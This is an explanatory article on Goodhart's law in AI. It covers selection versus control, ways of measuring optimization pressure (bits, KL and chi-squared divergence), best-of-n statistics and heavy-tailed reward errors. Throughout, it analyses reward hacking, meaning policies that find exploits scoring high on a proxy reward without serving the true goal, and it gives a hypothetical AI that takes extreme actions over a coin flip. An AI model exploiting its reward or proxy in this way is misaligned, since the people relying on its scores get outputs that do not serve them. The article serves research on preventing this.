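# Optimization pressure in Goodhart's law: selection, control and search

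## What it means to optimize a proxy

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure of a goal tends to become a worse guide to that goal once people or machines try to raise the measure. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy that a pattern found in past statistics is likely to break down once somebody uses it "for control purposes". Most people know the law in the words of the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." If a school drills its pupils for one exam, its scores can rise while the pupils learn no more than before. The law matters in artificial intelligence because designers can seldom write down everything they want from a system, so they give it something measurable to maximize.

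The true goal, written V, is what the designer wants. The proxy, written U, is a measurable stand-in for it. Optimizing the proxy means favoring options with high values of U, which can involve several quite different activities.

Suppose a company wants rockets that carry their crews safely. Nobody can measure this in advance, so the company trains a model to predict how highly its engineers would rate a design, a maneuver or a route, and uses the predicted rating as its proxy. (Garrabrant's *How does gradient descent interact with Goodhart* uses approval of rocket designs similarly.) The company might generate ten thousand designs and build the one that scores highest. It might program the guidance computer to recalculate the score from sensor readings during the flight and adjust the engines to keep it high. Or it might run a planning program before launch that simulates flights along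 different routes and picks the route that scores best.

U and V are the same in all three cases, but the dangers differ. The winning design may have won more because of the model's errors than because it is good. In flight there is one try instead of ten thousand. A bad sensor reading causes a wrong correction, which changes where the rocket is, and every later reading starts from there. The planned route may depend on a mistake in the simulator's physics that the company discovers only after launch.

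Some of the theory deliberately leaves these differences out. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth uses a model by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell in which a state of the world is a list of numerical features, the true goal depends on all of them, and the proxy depends on only some. Neth's toy example has two features, happiness x and beauty y, and the true goal is V = x + y. Limited resources impose the constraint 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, and neither feature can be below zero. V is highest, at about 6.64, when x and y are both about 3.32. Suppose beauty is hard to measure and the proxy is U = x. Maximizing U leads to x ≈ 4.25 and y = 0, where V is about 4.25. That is a loss if the starting state was (3, 3), where V is 6, but a slight gain if it was (2, 2), where V is 4.

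Any process that converges on the maximum of U ends in that corner. The model assumes nothing else about how the process moves, so, as Neth points out, it doesn't show how fast the damage occurs. This is a large omission in practice, because real optimizers usually stop well short of the maximum, and where they stop depends on the kind of optimizer.

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, sorted the failures by what breaks the link between proxy and goal:

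- Regressional: choosing high values of an imperfect proxy also means choosing large errors in it.
- Extremal: optimization reaches unusual states in which the familiar relation between proxy and goal no longer holds.
- Causal: the optimizer's own intervention destroys the relation, as when a teacher simply changes the grades.
- Adversarial: another agent, with goals of its own, takes advantage of the proxy.

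Their formal setup is a filter in which a regulator sets a threshold and permits only the states whose proxy value clears it. Filtering is enough to produce regressional and extremal failures, but a causal failure requires somebody to act on the system. This suggests that the type of optimizer matters, but the paper does not develop the point, and its two authors struggled with it in later discussions.

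### Selection and control

Writers on optimization had been describing an optimizer by how small a target it hits within a space of possibilities, a measure proposed by Eliezer Yudkowsky. In *Selection vs Control*, the AI alignment researcher Abram Demski (2019) distinguished two kinds of space that he thought people were conflating.

Selection works on candidates that the process can produce and examine. Demski's central example is simulated annealing, an algorithm that repeatedly constructs a candidate, such as one setting of a neural network's weights, and gets direct feedback on its quality. Such a process can try any element of the space, and the quality of one candidate does not depend on which others came before. Only the final output matters, so bad candidates along the way do no harm. The simplest selector is a filter, which passes some items and rejects the rest in a single round.

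The central example of control is a heat-seeking missile, which must convert sensor readings into fin movements. It flies only one path, and each decision affects both the outcome and the options that remain. Full feedback comes only at the end of the flight, too late to correct the missile's course.

This changes what "space of possibilities" means. For a selector the space is explicit, and an observer can compare the chosen element with one drawn at random. A controller realizes a single element, so its target is small only relative to paths it did not take. An observer has to construct those counterfactual paths, decide what an unoptimized flight would have looked like, and often also infer the goal, since nothing inside the controller need represent one. (This last difficulty is why there is a dispute over whether Goodhart's law applies to controllers at all.)

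Demski was responding to work on mesa-optimization, in which a trained model runs an optimization process of its own. Under that work's definition, a system is an optimizer only if it searches internally for options that score well on an explicitly represented objective. This definition rightly excludes a bottle cap, which has no meaningful sensors or actuators and keeps water in the bottle because someone optimized its shape. But it also excludes much more capable things, and Demski listed several.

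A thermostat has a sensor, an actuator and a rule for correcting deviations. Real thermostats store the target temperature, but one can imagine a more tangled device of the same kind in which no single part represents the target. A plant is something like a very complex version of that device, achieving complicated results in complicated surroundings with no apparent stored target. A guided missile may keep a simple model of the world to track what it is chasing, but it probably computes its course from formulas without comparing alternatives (Demski was unsure about real missiles). A chess program is a controller because it has to play each game well, move by move, without taking moves back. It also performs selection, because it examines huge numbers of possible moves before each real one.

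Only the chess program on this list passes the internal-search test for being an optimizer. Demski thought that systems start to resemble agents earlier on the list, but did not claim to know where. Even the bottle cap's place at the bottom is open to argument. One reader remarked that a cap pushes back in proportion to the pressure inside the bottle until it breaks, which makes it a proportional controller.

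### Three candidate criteria

The examples are clear enough, but a definition has to state which difference is essential. Demski tried three candidates and found a counterexample to each.

The quality of feedback is not enough to distinguish selection from control, although it does differ between them in some cases. A selector can evaluate any option, while a controller learns the full result too late to choose differently. There is also a continuum between the two. If evaluation is easy enough for the process to check every option, it outputs the best one, and as the difficulty of evaluation grows without limit, it has to commit to a single option without knowing whether it is a good one. But stochastic gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks, gets only noisy feedback, and a chess program cannot directly evaluate how good a move is, yet Demski counts both as selection.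 Similarly, a thermostat with perfect information about the room would still be a controller.

A reader who worked with control systems thought this whole picture was backwards. If a hot tub is at 60°F and should be at 102°F, no pattern of switching the heater on and off will beat leaving it on until the water is warm enough. The reader argued that control theory already gives the answer, so there is nothing left to search for, and that people resort to search when they don't understand the system well enough. Demski replied that search also benefits from knowledge. It does best in chess, where the rules are perfectly known and there is no randomness or hidden information. The reply seems right, and it means that selection and control can't be distinguished by how well the system is understood.

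The multi-armed bandit is a counterexample to the proposal that selection and control differ in whether earlier choices affect later ones. Under that proposal, a selector can return to a rejected candidate and find it as good as before, while a controller may have lost the option for good. In the bandit, a standard problem, a gambler faces several slot machines with unknown average payouts. The machines do not change, so no pull affects what a later pull is worth. Demski still calls it a control problem because the gambler really wins or loses money on each pull, and trying a doubtful machine uses a turn that could have gone to the one that looks best.

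Demski's third criterion is whether a process is offline or online. In an offline process, only the end result counts, so it is fine for gradient descent to run for millions of steps before it produces anything useful. In an online process, each result counts as it occurs. A company would hesitate to run the same algorithm on a live website, because performance can drop sharply before it improves. Demski considered this the best definition so far but rejected it too, because evolution by natural selection is obviously selection and yet looks more like an online process.

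This is the weakest of his counterexamples. As another reader pointed out, evolution does badly on Demski's own list of four marks of selection. It has only one of them, which is that organisms get direct feedback on their quality. Evolution can produce only small modifications of what already exists, and it has no final output. An organism's fitness also depends heavily on what evolved before it, because other organisms make up much of its environment. If evolution is a mixed case, the online–offline criterion still holds, and it is the most useful of the three for questions about Goodhart's law because it determines the consequences of an error. A selector can safely produce any number of exploitative candidates as long as it does not output one, whereas a controller has already acted on each error by the time anybody can detect it.

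### How the two combine

Most systems of interest contain both selection and control. Demski observes that the best known way to build a powerful controller is to put a search inside it. The chess program does this, as does the route planner in the rocket example, which compares many routes before the company's single flight. Such a system can be judged as a selector, by how high the options it finds rank according to its model, or as a controller, by how well things go in the world. These judgments diverge where the model is wrong, which is why Demski compared confusing selection with control to confusing a map with the territory.

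Search also produces controllers. Engineers can train a neural network to steer a robot using gradients from a physics simulation, and natural selection produces organisms through trials in the real world. The search itself often contains a small controller. Computing time spent on an evaluation cannot be recovered, so the rule that chooses the next candidate follows a single path and corrects it by feedback. When each evaluation takes a lot of computing time, some algorithms model the scores and use the model to plan their next tests, which puts another search inside that controller. Whether a system counts as selection or control therefore depends on the level at which it is described. For example, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) may be selection during the training run but not when the trained system is at work.

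David Manheim thought selection and control lay on a rough continuum that was missing one extreme, which *What does optimization mean again* (Manheim, 2019) calls direct solution. Early in a rocket program, engineers may have a few smooth equations relating fuel, weight and trajectory, which they can solve for the optimum without trying any candidates. Later they simulate many designs, then build and test some, and finally a guidance system flies the finished rocket. Manheim places gradient descent between selection and control because it moves through the space step by step, but he regards it as selection in nearly all actual uses.

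A reader objected to making direct solution a new category and would have classed it as selection. The reader also asked whether the category depends on the problem having a unique optimum, a formula for the answer, or a proof that the answer is optimal, since a problem can have one of these without the others. The objection holds for the result, because solving for the maximum of U gives the same design as checking every possible design and keeping the best, along with any errors in U at that point. But direct solution involves no series of candidates, so counting tries is not a useful way to measure how much it optimizes.

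### Structure and behavior

Demski ended his essay unsure whether he had been classifying objects at all. The idea of selection describes what happens inside a process, where options are tried and evaluated. The idea of control mostly describes results, however they are produced. But one can also analyze a selector from outside. People who ask how a trained network will perform on new data are treating the whole training run as a single attempt at a decision. And one can analyze a controller from inside by trying to identify its beliefs, goals and plans, as decision theory does. Perhaps, then, selection and control are two kinds of analysis, and both apply to a chess program.

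Adam Shimi, another alignment researcher, separates internal optimization, meaning search, from external optimization, Alex Flint's notion of a system that reliably moves its surroundings toward a small set of states. Shimi treats the first as a subset of the second, so every system that searches also optimizes externally, though many systems optimize externally without searching. Critics doubted this because a program can search using a badly mistaken model of the world and move nothing outside itself toward any target. Shimi answered that the search still drives the computer's own memory toward a particular state, but this counts the computer as part of the surroundings, which doesn't help if the concern is what happens to the rocket. It seems better to treat internal and external optimization as two properties that often occur together. A proxy can then fail in what the search selects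 or in what the system brings about.

A more recent essay, *Optimisation*, classifies optimized behavior by how it arises. Behavior can achieve an outcome because predictions guided it there, as when a hacker works out a way into a secure system, or because a process selected for it, as when bacteria become resistant to antibiotics. In new circumstances, a predictive optimizer keeps working toward its goal as far as its model of the world allows, while selected behavior often continues unchanged and fails to achieve the outcome. Readers disagreed over where gradient descent belongs, since it has no population of competing candidates, and some argued that prediction is itself a kind of internal selection among hypotheses.

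### Terms for trained systems

Most experiments on Goodhart's law in AI involve systems that learn a policy, which is the rule or trained model that maps situations to actions, or prompts to responses. A rocket's guidance program and the language model behind a chatbot are both policies. The base policy is the policy before optimization against the proxy begins. For a chatbot, this is typically a model that has learned to continue human text and perhaps to imitate examples of good answers.

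The proxy in reinforcement learning is the reward, the number the training algorithm uses to measure how well the policy did. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* notes that it is impractical to capture a complex real task perfectly in a reward function, and that the reward is often better regarded as a proxy for the objective than as its definition. For language models, the reward often comes from a reward model. People mark the better response in each pair, and the reward model learns from these preferences to score any response. The reward model stands in for human judgment, as the approval score stood in for the engineers.

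An exploit is an output or behavior that scores high on the proxy without serving the true goal, such as a rocket design that wins approval through a persuasive message hidden in the drawings. An exploit doesn't have to be intentional. A search that models the reviewers might find such a design by working out what would persuade them, but a simple filter over enough random designs could also find one by chance.

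## How the amount of optimization is measured

A rocket company that chooses designs by a proxy is more likely to build one that exploits the proxy if it compares ten billion designs than if it compares two. Optimization pressure is how strongly a process favors high proxy values, compared with what would have occurred without the process. Researchers have not settled on a unit for it. They use the number of samples, bits of selection, KL divergence from the base policy, and the proxy score that the process reaches.

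### Samples and bits of selection

The number of samples is the easiest of these measures to obtain. Best-of-n draws n candidates from a base policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, so finding n requires no information about the candidates themselves. But n is the same for a thousand nearly identical designs as for a thousand varied ones, and it has no obvious meaning for a process that doesn't draw independent candidates.

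Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, proposed measuring the result instead. Take the outcome that a process achieved, find the share of all possible outcomes that rank at least as high by that process's preferences, and compute

bits = log₂(1 / share).

An outcome in the top millionth scores about 20 bits and one in the top trillionth about 40, because each extra bit halves the share of outcomes that rank at least as high. The calculation requires ranking and weighting the outcomes. For Goodhart's law, it is natural to rank them by the proxy U and weight them by their probability under the base policy. On average, only one in n + 1 of the base policy's outputs would beat the winner of best-of-n, so choosing the best of a thousand applies roughly log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits, of optimization.

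Without a base policy, someone has to choose the weights, and that choice can greatly change the measurement. A design in the top thousandth of what engineers would draw may be in the top trillionth of random arrangements of metal. Yudkowsky acknowledged that nobody can calculate exact figures for the vast majority of real problems. He offered the measure as an ideal standard, comparable to exact Bayesian updating.

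Readers of Yudkowsky's essay objected that the measure leaves out how many trials the optimizer needed and depends mostly on the size of the space. The philosopher Toby Ord compared two tasks, each with an output of ten million bits. In the first, no two neighboring bits may differ, so only two outputs are acceptable (all zeros or all ones) and the task requires 9,999,999 bits of optimization. In the second, the output must be a pleasant song in MP3 format. Far more outputs qualify, so the song requires fewer bits, even though songwriting is hard and a few lines of code solve the first task. Yudkowsky replied that the first task looks easy only because people immediately see the short program that solves it. It would be harder than the second for a process that tried random strings and received only a pass or fail for each one.

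Another reader imagined two climbers in landscapes of equal size, one on a single hill and the other in a mountain range with many false summits. Both score the same number of bits for reaching the highest point, though the second climber needs a much better method. Yudkowsky answered that this reader wanted to measure effort. A later commenter accepted the distinction and added that people who speak of "optimization pressure" often mean the effort. For Goodhart's law, the result seems better to measure, since an exploit does the same damage however much effort it took to find.

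A more troubling objection is that bits can be a poor predictor of damage. Suppose an AI's only goal is that a coin does not come up heads on its next flip. It can exert slightly less than one bit of optimization, even if it vaporizes the coin and builds a Dyson sphere (a structure around a star that captures its energy) to power endless checks that the coin is gone. The measure covers only what the ranking covers, and when a proxy fails, the damage is often in what the proxy leaves out.

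The amount measured also depends on what counts as one use of an optimizer. A machine that always solves a puzzle with eight equally likely states exerts three bits on one puzzle and six bits on two, but it would be odd to call it more powerful after the second. One reader therefore proposed using "pressure" for the total number of bits and "power" for the expected number per use. Researchers who study language models similarly average over prompts, so that a chatbot's figure does not grow with its number of users.

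### KL divergence from the base policy

Experiments on language models mostly use KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. If π₀ is the base policy and π is the policy after optimization, then

KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(y) ln[π(y) / π₀(y)],

where the sum runs over every possible output y. In practice, experimenters draw outputs from the new policy, work out how many times likelier each one is than before, and average the logarithms of those ratios. Natural logarithms give the result in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. The calculation needs the probabilities that both policies assign to a text, which are available for most language models. It doesn't need a ranking, a proxy or a goal, so KL measures how much a policy has changed and not whether it has improved.

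For best-of-n there is a formula. Let q be the fraction of the base policy's outputs that score below a given output. If scores are continuous, so that there are no ties, q is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1 for a single draw. The winner of n draws falls below some level τ only if all n draws do, which has probability τⁿ. The probability density of the winner's q is therefore nqⁿ⁻¹. Best-of-n chooses by score alone, so it makes each output nqⁿ⁻¹ times as likely as it was under the base policy. Averaging the logarithm of this factor over the winners gives

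KL = ∫₀¹ nqⁿ⁻¹ ln(nqⁿ⁻¹) dq = ln n + (n − 1) ∫₀¹ nqⁿ⁻¹ ln q dq.

The last integral equals −1/n, so

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

For n = 1,000, the KL divergence is 6.91 − 1.00 = 5.91 nats, or 8.5 bits, compared with 10.0 bits from log₂ n. The KL figure is lower because all thousand draws miss the top thousandth about 37% of the time.

Drawing until an output clears the threshold guarantees a result in the top thousandth. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues show in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (2025) that if a share w of the base policy's outputs would clear the threshold, the KL divergence is exactly ln(1/w), which is the bits of selection converted to nats. With w = 1/1,000, this method takes a thousand draws on average, the same number as best-of-1,000, but its KL divergence is higher, at 6.91 nats. Bits of selection and KL divergence are therefore equivalent for a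 strict filter but not for best-of-n.

Large increases in n add little KL. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, fitted a curve to best-of-n results with up to 1,000 samples and then tested its predictions with up to 60,000. Using sixty times as many samples raised the KL by only about 4.1 nats, to 10.0.

Many papers treated the formula as exact, but Beirami and colleagues proved that it is in general only an upper bound. Their simplest counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Best-of-n returns the worse one with probability 1/2ⁿ, so with many samples it almost always returns the better one. Always returning the better one would give the maximum possible KL divergence from the original model, which is ln 2, or about 0.69 nats. The formula gives 5.91 nats at n = 1,000 and keeps growing with n.

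The formula is accurate when n times the probability of the winning output is small, so that the same text rarely turns up twice. This usually holds for long responses but not for questions with few plausible answers. In hand-picked tests with Gemma 9B, a Google language model, the formula was already well above the true value at about 20 samples for the prompt "What is the capital of France?"

The true curve can also rise in steps. One of their examples has five possible outputs, the best of which has a probability of one in 10,000. The KL divergence levels off after a few samples, then climbs again at around 10,000, when the rare output begins to appear. If that output is an exploit, experiments with a few hundred samples would show almost no sign of it. The curve also levels off when the proxy only passes or fails each output. Once nearly every batch contains a pass, drawing more samples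 changes almost nothing, however varied the outputs are.

### Why results appear against the square root of KL

Graphs of overoptimization usually have the square root of KL on the horizontal axis. Gao and colleagues justify this by noting that KL behaves like a squared distance. For example, suppose the base policy's proxy scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Shifting the whole distribution upward by m produces a KL of m²/2 nats, and no other change raises the mean by m with a smaller KL. A KL of K nats can therefore raise the average score by at most √(2K) standard deviations. Doubling this maximum gain takes four times the KL, and a graph of the best possible average score against √KL is a straight line.

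At a KL divergence of 5.91 nats, the mean can rise by at most 3.44 standard deviations. Best-of-1,000 has this divergence, and its average winner is 3.24 standard deviations above the original mean, so it achieves most of the possible increase.

| Samples | log₂ n (bits) | KL (nats) | KL (bits) | Highest possible mean score | Mean score of best-of-n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.3 | 1.40 | 2.0 | 1.67 | 1.54 |
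| 100 | 6.6 | 3.62 | 5.2 | 2.69 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 5.91 | 8.5 | 3.44 | 3.24 |
| 60,000 | 15.9 | 10.00 | 14.4 | 4.47 | 4.27 |

(The table assumes normally distributed scores and gives them in standard deviations.)

Real scores need not be normal. Gao and colleagues found that proxy scores eventually grew roughly in line with √KL, but a straight line did not fit their best-of-n data well. For a broader class of rewards with thin tails, called sub-Gaussian, earlier work had proved that the square root is an upper limit. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, replaced this limit with an exact expression. They consider training that maximizes the average reward minus a penalty of λ times the KL divergence. The best possible policy multiplies each output's probability by e^(U/λ) and rescales the probabilities so that they add up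 to one. Its gain in average reward is

λ × [KL(π‖π₀) + KL(π₀‖π)].

The sum in brackets is the Jeffreys divergence, which adds the KL divergences in both directions. The result shows that the relation between gain and KL divergence depends on the shape of the score distribution. The paper's claim that this disproves the square-root relation is too strong, because that relation still holds for standard normal scores. In that case, the best policy shifts the mean by m = 1/λ and the KL divergence in each direction is m²/2, so both expressions give a gain of exactly m.

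Monteiro Paes and colleagues also express the gain in terms of the base policy alone. If training uses the proxy U, the gain in the true goal V is the covariance, across the base policy's outputs, between V and the weight e^(U/λ) divided by its average. When λ is large, the weights are nearly equal and the ordinary correlation between proxy and goal determines the gain. As λ shrinks, a few outputs with the highest proxy scores carry almost all the weight, so the gain depends on how well those few score on V. One can estimate the gain without any training, but the estimate needs more samples as those outputs become rarer. In their tests on safety and summarization, best-of-n came close to the theoretical limit, while two common reinforcement learning algorithms fell well short of it.

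### The proxy score as a unit

One could also skip these conversions and report the proxy score that the process reached. This requires only the proxy and works for any optimizer, including a guidance system or an engineer who solves a formula directly. Gao and colleagues suggest the proxy score as an alternative to KL because reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-n for the same gain, whereas the two methods look more alike when compared at equal proxy scores.

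A proxy's scale is arbitrary, which makes its score hard to use as a measure of optimization. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) points out that multiplying every reward by a positive constant does not change which candidate best-of-n picks, so the same selection can have a score of 3 or 300. Gao and colleagues set each reward model's average score for the initial policy to zero and recalibrated its scale. Converting the score to a rank among the base policy's outputs also removes the arbitrary scale, but the unit is then bits of selection again.

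A score also doesn't show how the process reached it. Of two policies with the same average score, one may give moderately better answers throughout, while the other gives mostly ordinary answers and an occasional exploit that scores very high.

### Where the units break down

KL can rise without any optimization of the proxy. Suppose a chatbot opens its responses with one of a thousand equally likely greetings, none of which affects the score, and training happens to make it always use the same one. That change raises KL by ln 1,000, or 6.91 nats, which is more than choosing the best of a thousand responses would raise it, without improving the score.

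A small KL divergence can also hide a large change in behavior. Suppose an exploit has a probability of one in a billion under the base policy, and training raises this to one in a hundred while leaving everything else in proportion. The exploit is now ten million times as likely, but the KL divergence is only about 0.15 nats, because the average includes the 99% of responses whose probabilities have hardly changed. This is less than the 0.19 nats from keeping the better of two samples. Gao and colleagues mention both kinds of change, and conclude that KL is useful for tracking one optimization method but should not be used to compare different ones.

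Gradient descent poses a different problem for bits of selection. A grid with ten possible settings for each of 50 parameters has 10⁵⁰ points, so finding the best one amounts to 166 bits, which is impossible by random sampling. Gradient descent might find it in a few thousand steps if the landscape is smooth, because it can follow the slope at each point. Doubling the number of settings per parameter adds another 50 bits if gradient descent still finds the best point, even though it does hardly any more work.

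*What does optimization mean again* points out that gradient descent compares few points and examines one neighborhood in fine detail, so it never ranks the whole space. An optimizer that locates a small peak precisely may miss a far better region that a coarser optimizer would find. Manheim regarded the coarser one as clearly more powerful but did not know how to express this. In principle, Yudkowsky's definition ranks the two correctly, because the coarser optimizer's result would be higher in a complete ranking of the space, but in practice nobody has that ranking. In the discussion, Demski similarly said that the definition still basically made sense but that the picture of optimization as random search did not.

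A reader suggested measuring the amount of optimization in training by how much the distribution of a network's weights narrows between random initialization and the end of training. Manheim replied that this measure is not comparable with Yudkowsky's, which concerns outcomes rather than weights.

The time spent searching is not a good substitute either. Manheim argued that a long search may only mean that the problem is hard or the method inefficient. He considered it more worrying if the proxy value is extreme compared with most of the space, or if some input has become extremely large or small. A reader brought up early stopping, which means ending a training run before its results on new data get worse, and Demski agreed it was a good point. The two positions are compatible. More steps usually mean more pressure for one method on one problem, but the number of steps is of little use for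 comparing a slow optimizer with a fast one.

Some failures need very little optimization pressure by any measure. In Manheim's example, someone trying to fill a cup with as much water as possible moves the cup to catch more and breaks it against a wall. This is a causal failure, and the amount of water was not extreme.

### Heavy-tailed errors

Developers often penalize KL divergence from the base policy during training, hoping that a policy close to the base policy can't go far wrong. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that this penalty can fail completely. They write the proxy as U = V + X, where V is the true utility and X is the error, and ask how often the base policy produces very large errors. A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x. Extreme values are still rare,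 but much less rare than under a normal distribution.

If the proxy reward has a heavy tail under the base policy and a finite mean, then for any target, however high, and any KL budget, however small, some policy exceeds the target within the budget. The construction is simple. Choose a very high score t and raise the probability of exceeding it to c/t. These outputs alone then contribute at least c to the average. The cost is approximately

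(c/t) × ln[(c/t) / P(U > t)].

With a heavy tail, one can choose t so that this cost is as close to zero as one likes.

For example, suppose the probability that a score exceeds t is 1/t³ for every t above 1. Raising the probability of a score above a million to one in ten thousand adds at least 100 to the mean, and the KL divergence from the original distribution is about 0.003 nats. Raising the probability of a score above a hundred million to one in a million also adds at least 100, with a divergence of about 0.00004 nats. Under a standard normal curve, raising the mean by 100 requires 5,000 nats.

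If the true goal V has a light tail, its average can't move far when KL is close to zero, so it stays near its starting level while U grows without limit. This part of the argument doesn't assume that V and X are independent. The version for language models assumes that each action has a predictable result and that the reward depends only on the finished text, which is realistic because the model adds one token after another.

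The outcome is much better with light tails. V grows without limit under the best policy as the KL penalty shrinks, provided that V and X are independent and light-tailed, V has no upper bound, and U is continuous. Independence is a strong assumption, and Kwa and colleagues say it does not seem to hold in practice.

The difference between heavy and light tails matters not only for KL but also for a filter that passes only outputs with U above a threshold, again assuming that V and X are independent. As the threshold rises, the average V of the outputs that pass returns to its unfiltered value if the error's tail is heavy enough and V's is sufficiently lighter. If the error's tail is light enough and V is unbounded above, the average V grows without limit. Thirty bits of selection can therefore raise the average V a great deal or hardly at all, depending on the tails.

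These theorems show that bad policies with low KL exist, but they don't show that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think that with an ordinary KL penalty, the reward and the KL divergence are both more likely to keep growing. They are more worried about training that holds KL at a fixed value, as some systems do. Once the reward is large, a policy trained this way may gain more from making its exploits more extreme than from improving its other answers.

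"Catastrophic Goodhart" tested two open reward models for heavy tails. Starling 7B-alpha's scores for 16,000 responses by Llama 7B-chat were approximately normal. Scores for random strings of tokens also looked normal with the smaller reward model but were ambiguous with Starling. Because 16,000 samples provide little information about events rarer than one in 16,000, the study also searched for token sequences that Starling would score highly. The best one was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. These results are reassuring about the two models, but both were small, and the results are little evidence about rewards from other sources. A developer can rule out the problem by using a reward with an upper limit.

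### Coverage and chi-squared divergence

Theorists have been looking for a measure that does not overlook large changes to rare outputs. One candidate is the chi-squared divergence,

χ²(π‖π₀) = Σ π(y)²/π₀(y) − 1.

Chi-squared divergence averages the ratio between the new and old probabilities, whereas KL averages its logarithm, so chi-squared is far more sensitive to outputs that have become much likelier. For best-of-n with continuous scores, it equals n²/(2n − 1) − 1, which is about 499 when n is 1,000. For an exploit whose probability rises from one in a billion to one in a hundred, it is about 100,000. KL is larger for the best-of-n case (5.91 nats) than for the exploit (0.15 nats).

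Chi-squared divergence also limits how much a small change in the policy can raise the reward. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality implies that the average of U can rise by at most √χ² times the standard deviation of U under the base policy. This holds even for heavy tails, as long as the standard deviation is finite, so the earlier trick of gaining unlimited reward with almost no change in the policy is impossible.

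*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) uses this kind of penalty in an algorithm for choosing among a model's responses, and gives guarantees about the true reward when the reward model is wrong. The guarantees depend on coverage, the probability the base policy gives to good responses. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) also measures distortion by chi-squared divergence, and adjusts the strength of selection according to the tail of the reward distribution.

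*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* describes the choice of chi-squared as ad hoc and favors a more general measure, the E_M-divergence, which is closely related to coverage. It takes the amount by which each output's probability under the new policy exceeds M times its probability under the base policy, if it does, and adds these amounts up. Best-of-1,000 never makes an output more than a thousand times as likely, so its E_M-divergence at M = 1,000 is zero. For the policy with the rare exploit, the value is about 0.01, almost exactly the probability that the exploit now occurs. That seems easier to interpret than 0.15 nats or a chi-squared of 100,000. But none of these measures involves the true goal, so they would have the same values if the rare output were a good answer instead of an exploit.

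### Bits about the goal

In this literature, "bits" can also measure how much information a proxy contains about the goal. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) treats the true reward and the proxy as uncertain quantities and computes their mutual information, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. If a designer conveys the goal in a message of fixed length and an agent builds the proxy from that message alone, the message must have at least that many bits.

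Bits of selection measure how far a process has pushed toward high proxy values, not how much information it has about the goal. Suppose a company trains a reward model on 90,000 comparisons, each of which records only which of two responses is better. The reward model can hold at most 90,000 bits about what the company wants. Drawing 60,000 responses instead of 1,000 adds about six bits of selection, by the log₂ n count, but no information about the goal, which only more or better feedback can add.

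A proxy with no information about the goal can still direct a lot of optimization. Marklund and colleagues give the example of a reward network with random weights and no human feedback. Choosing the output it scores highest out of a thousand applies ten bits of selection, all irrelevant to the goal. They argue that in a complex environment a highly capable agent would need an impractically large number of bits of information about the goal to be safe, and that a designer who can't supply them should limit the agent's capabilities instead. Their argument assumes an agent that knows its environment and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward, so it does not give a safe number of bits for an optimizer that stops earlier.

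## Choosing the best from a fixed pool of candidates

In best-of-n, the proxy affects only the final choice. When the rocket company selects designs this way, its generator produces all n designs without access to the approval model. Raising n gives the company more designs to choose from, but it doesn't change the generator or how often it produces a particular kind of design.

For this reason, the fact that a design won is no evidence about its quality beyond its score. If U\* and V\* are the winner's proxy score and true value, then

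E[V\* | U\* = u] = E[V | U = u].

The left side is the average true value of winners that score u, and the right side is the average for all draws that score u. To prove they are equal, suppose the first design wins with a score of u, so U₁ = u and the other n − 1 designs score lower. The draws are independent, so the other designs' scores carry no information about V₁, and the expected value of V₁ is still E[V | U = u]. The same argument works whichever design wins.

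The argument applies to the whole distribution of true values as well as the average. If 2% of all designs that score 95 have a hidden fault, then a winner that scores 95 has a 2% chance of the fault, whether it beat ten designs or ten million. Selection can only expose errors that the proxy already makes on the generator's designs. The 2% may not hold if an engineer keeps editing a design until its score rises, because the edits may add features that the approval model overrates.

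The effect of n is to move the winner along a curve that exists before anyone selects anything. Let v(q) be the average true value of draws at rank q, where q again runs from 0 for the lowest proxy score to 1 for the highest. The winner's rank has density nqⁿ⁻¹, so

E[V\*] = ∫₀¹ v(q) nqⁿ⁻¹ dq.

If v(q) rises all the way to q = 1, more candidates always help. They can do harm only if the curve falls somewhere.

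### Light and heavy tails

Suppose the proxy is U = V + W, where the true value V and the error W are independent and both follow a standard normal distribution. U then has a standard deviation of √2. The best of 1,000 draws is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the top proxy score averages about 4.58. V and W contribute equally to U on average, so E[V | U = u] = u/2 and the winner's true value averages about 2.29, half its proxy score. That is still far better than the average of 0 for a random design, and even selecting directly on V would have given only 3.24.

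El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart’s law, with an application to value alignment*, study the correlation between proxy and goal among the candidates with the highest proxy scores. They call Goodhart's law weak if this correlation goes to zero as selection gets stricter, making further selection useless, and strong if it becomes negative, making further selection harmful. With normal errors the correlation goes to zero, but extremely slowly. In the example above it is 0.71 among all draws and about 0.25 among the top thousandth. Stricter selection still helps in this example, because each extra point of U adds half a point of V. The correlation falls because the top scores are close together.

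An exponential error makes further selection useless. Suppose a candidate's true value V is uniform between 0 and 1, its independent error W has density e⁻ʷ for w ≥ 0, and its score is V + W. If the score is u > 1, the relative likelihood of each true value v is e^(−(u−v)) = e^(−u) × e^v. A higher u changes the first factor equally for every v, so the odds between true values stay the same. The average V is therefore 0.58 at every score above 1, compared with 0.50 for a random draw.

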